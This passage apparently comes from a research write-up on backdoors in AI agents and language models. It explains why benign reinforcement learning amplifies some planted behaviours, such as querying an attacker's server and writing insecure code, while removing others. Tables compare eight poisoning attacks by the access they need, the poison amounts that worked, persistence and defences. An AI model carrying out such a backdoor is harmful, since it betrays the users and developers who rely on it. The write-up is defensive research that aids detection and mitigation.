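Clean training removed the backdoor in these experiments, left the one from pretraining in place, and greatly strengthened the habit of asking an attacker's server for answers. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* proposes that these outcomes differ because training strengthens behaviour that raises the reward, suppresses behaviour that lowers it, and does not strengthen behaviour unrelated to it.

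The formula for the average push gives a more exact version. If the situation that sets off the behaviour occurs in a share d of attempts, the push is proportional to

d × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

The sign of the last factor determines whether the behaviour grows or fades. If d or p is zero, the behaviour does not change, whatever reward it would have earned. The table applies this to planted behaviours that later went through training with accurate rewards.

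| Planted behaviour | Does it occur during the later training? | Reward when it occurs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the attacker's server for answers | Yes, rarely at first | Higher | Rises from 0–0.2% to 40–98% of attempts |
| Insecure code that the server adds to its answers | Yes, with the correct answers | Higher | Rises from 6% to 72% of code written without the server |
| Bad moves in Breakout, ordinary clean game | No | – | Average score with the trigger barely changes, from 8 to 11 |
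| Bad moves in Breakout, with a reconstructed trigger | Yes | Lower | Average score with the trigger recovers from 8 to 269 |
| Harmful command planted in pretraining | Almost never | – | Success rate stays at about 92% |
| Harmful answers planted in fine-tuning | Almost never | – | Success rate falls from over 90% to near zero |

The first five rows fit, including the insecure code, which receives no reward itself but appears alongside correct answers. The two Breakout rows are the best evidence that low rewards given while the trigger is present remove a backdoor, although the defence used there, BIRD, also reset some of the agent's neurons before retraining.

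The last row doesn't fit, because the clean preference data contained no planted triggers and should have given the models no reason to unlearn their response to them. The formula treats each situation separately, but training a neural network on one situation also changes its behavior in similar ones. The preference data consisted largely of harmful requests, and the trigger was an ordinary English sentence at the end of such a request. A model that learns from this data to refuse harmful requests more firmly may therefore also refuse them when the trigger is added.

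The backdoor from pretraining supports this explanation. The researchers who planted it used safety preferences from the same public collection for DPO, and its success rate hardly changed. Their triggered requests were harmless computing tasks, so training the model to refuse harmful requests did not cover them. But they also used far more poison, about 100 million tokens compared with at most a few hundred short examples, and a more deeply learned behaviour may last longer. Separating the two causes would require planting both behaviours in the same model with the same amount of poison.

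A developer therefore can't count on clean training to remove a backdoor. Clean training is most likely to help when it gives the unwanted behaviour a lower reward and covers situations close to those in which the backdoor acts.

### The eight cases compared

The amounts of poison below are in different units and can't be ranked. Most experiments ended once the attack had succeeded, so there is little evidence on how long its effects last. Several of the most promising defences are based on how a particular attack works, but nobody appears to have tested them against that attack.

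| Case | Access the attacker needs | Amount that worked | Persistence | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards | Rewards in a log or on their way to the agent | Changes of under 1% in total size in one log; 1% of steps in some live runs | Lasts as long as the developer uses the log; a live agent that keeps exploring can recover | Voting among policies trained on separate parts of the log, if few attempts are false |
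| Hidden triggers in games | The agent's images and rewards | 0.025% of frames | Survives more training in a clean game | Reconstructing the trigger and retraining with true rewards, which may miss newer attacks |
| Tampered simulator | Observations and the effects of actions | Triggers on 0.3–1% of steps, plus random actions on 0.1–2.3% | Carried over to two real robots; further training untested | Simulator code that the developer can review and install safely |
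| False preferences | Prompts and comparisons | About 5% with PPO; 0.5–2% with DPO | Further clean training untested | Different people to write prompts and judge responses (untested) |
| Users' votes | Ordinary accounts | 200 of 2,000 votes; about 1% for false news in multiple-choice tests | Untested | Ignoring votes on text that the user supplied (untested) |
| Poisoned tasks | A dataset that the developer uses | 200 tasks, or about 2% | Mostly survives retraining on a few clean examples | Filtering the tasks, and giving harmful attempts a reward of zero (untested) |
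| Other people's machines | A place in the training network | A quarter of the attempts | Untested after the attacker leaves | Checking each token against the model's own choices, with fixed random numbers where possible |
| Outside services | A few fine-tuning examples and a server the agent can reach | 9 to about 3,000 examples | Learned preferences and insecure code remain without the server | Limiting network access and reviewing every address the agent contacts |
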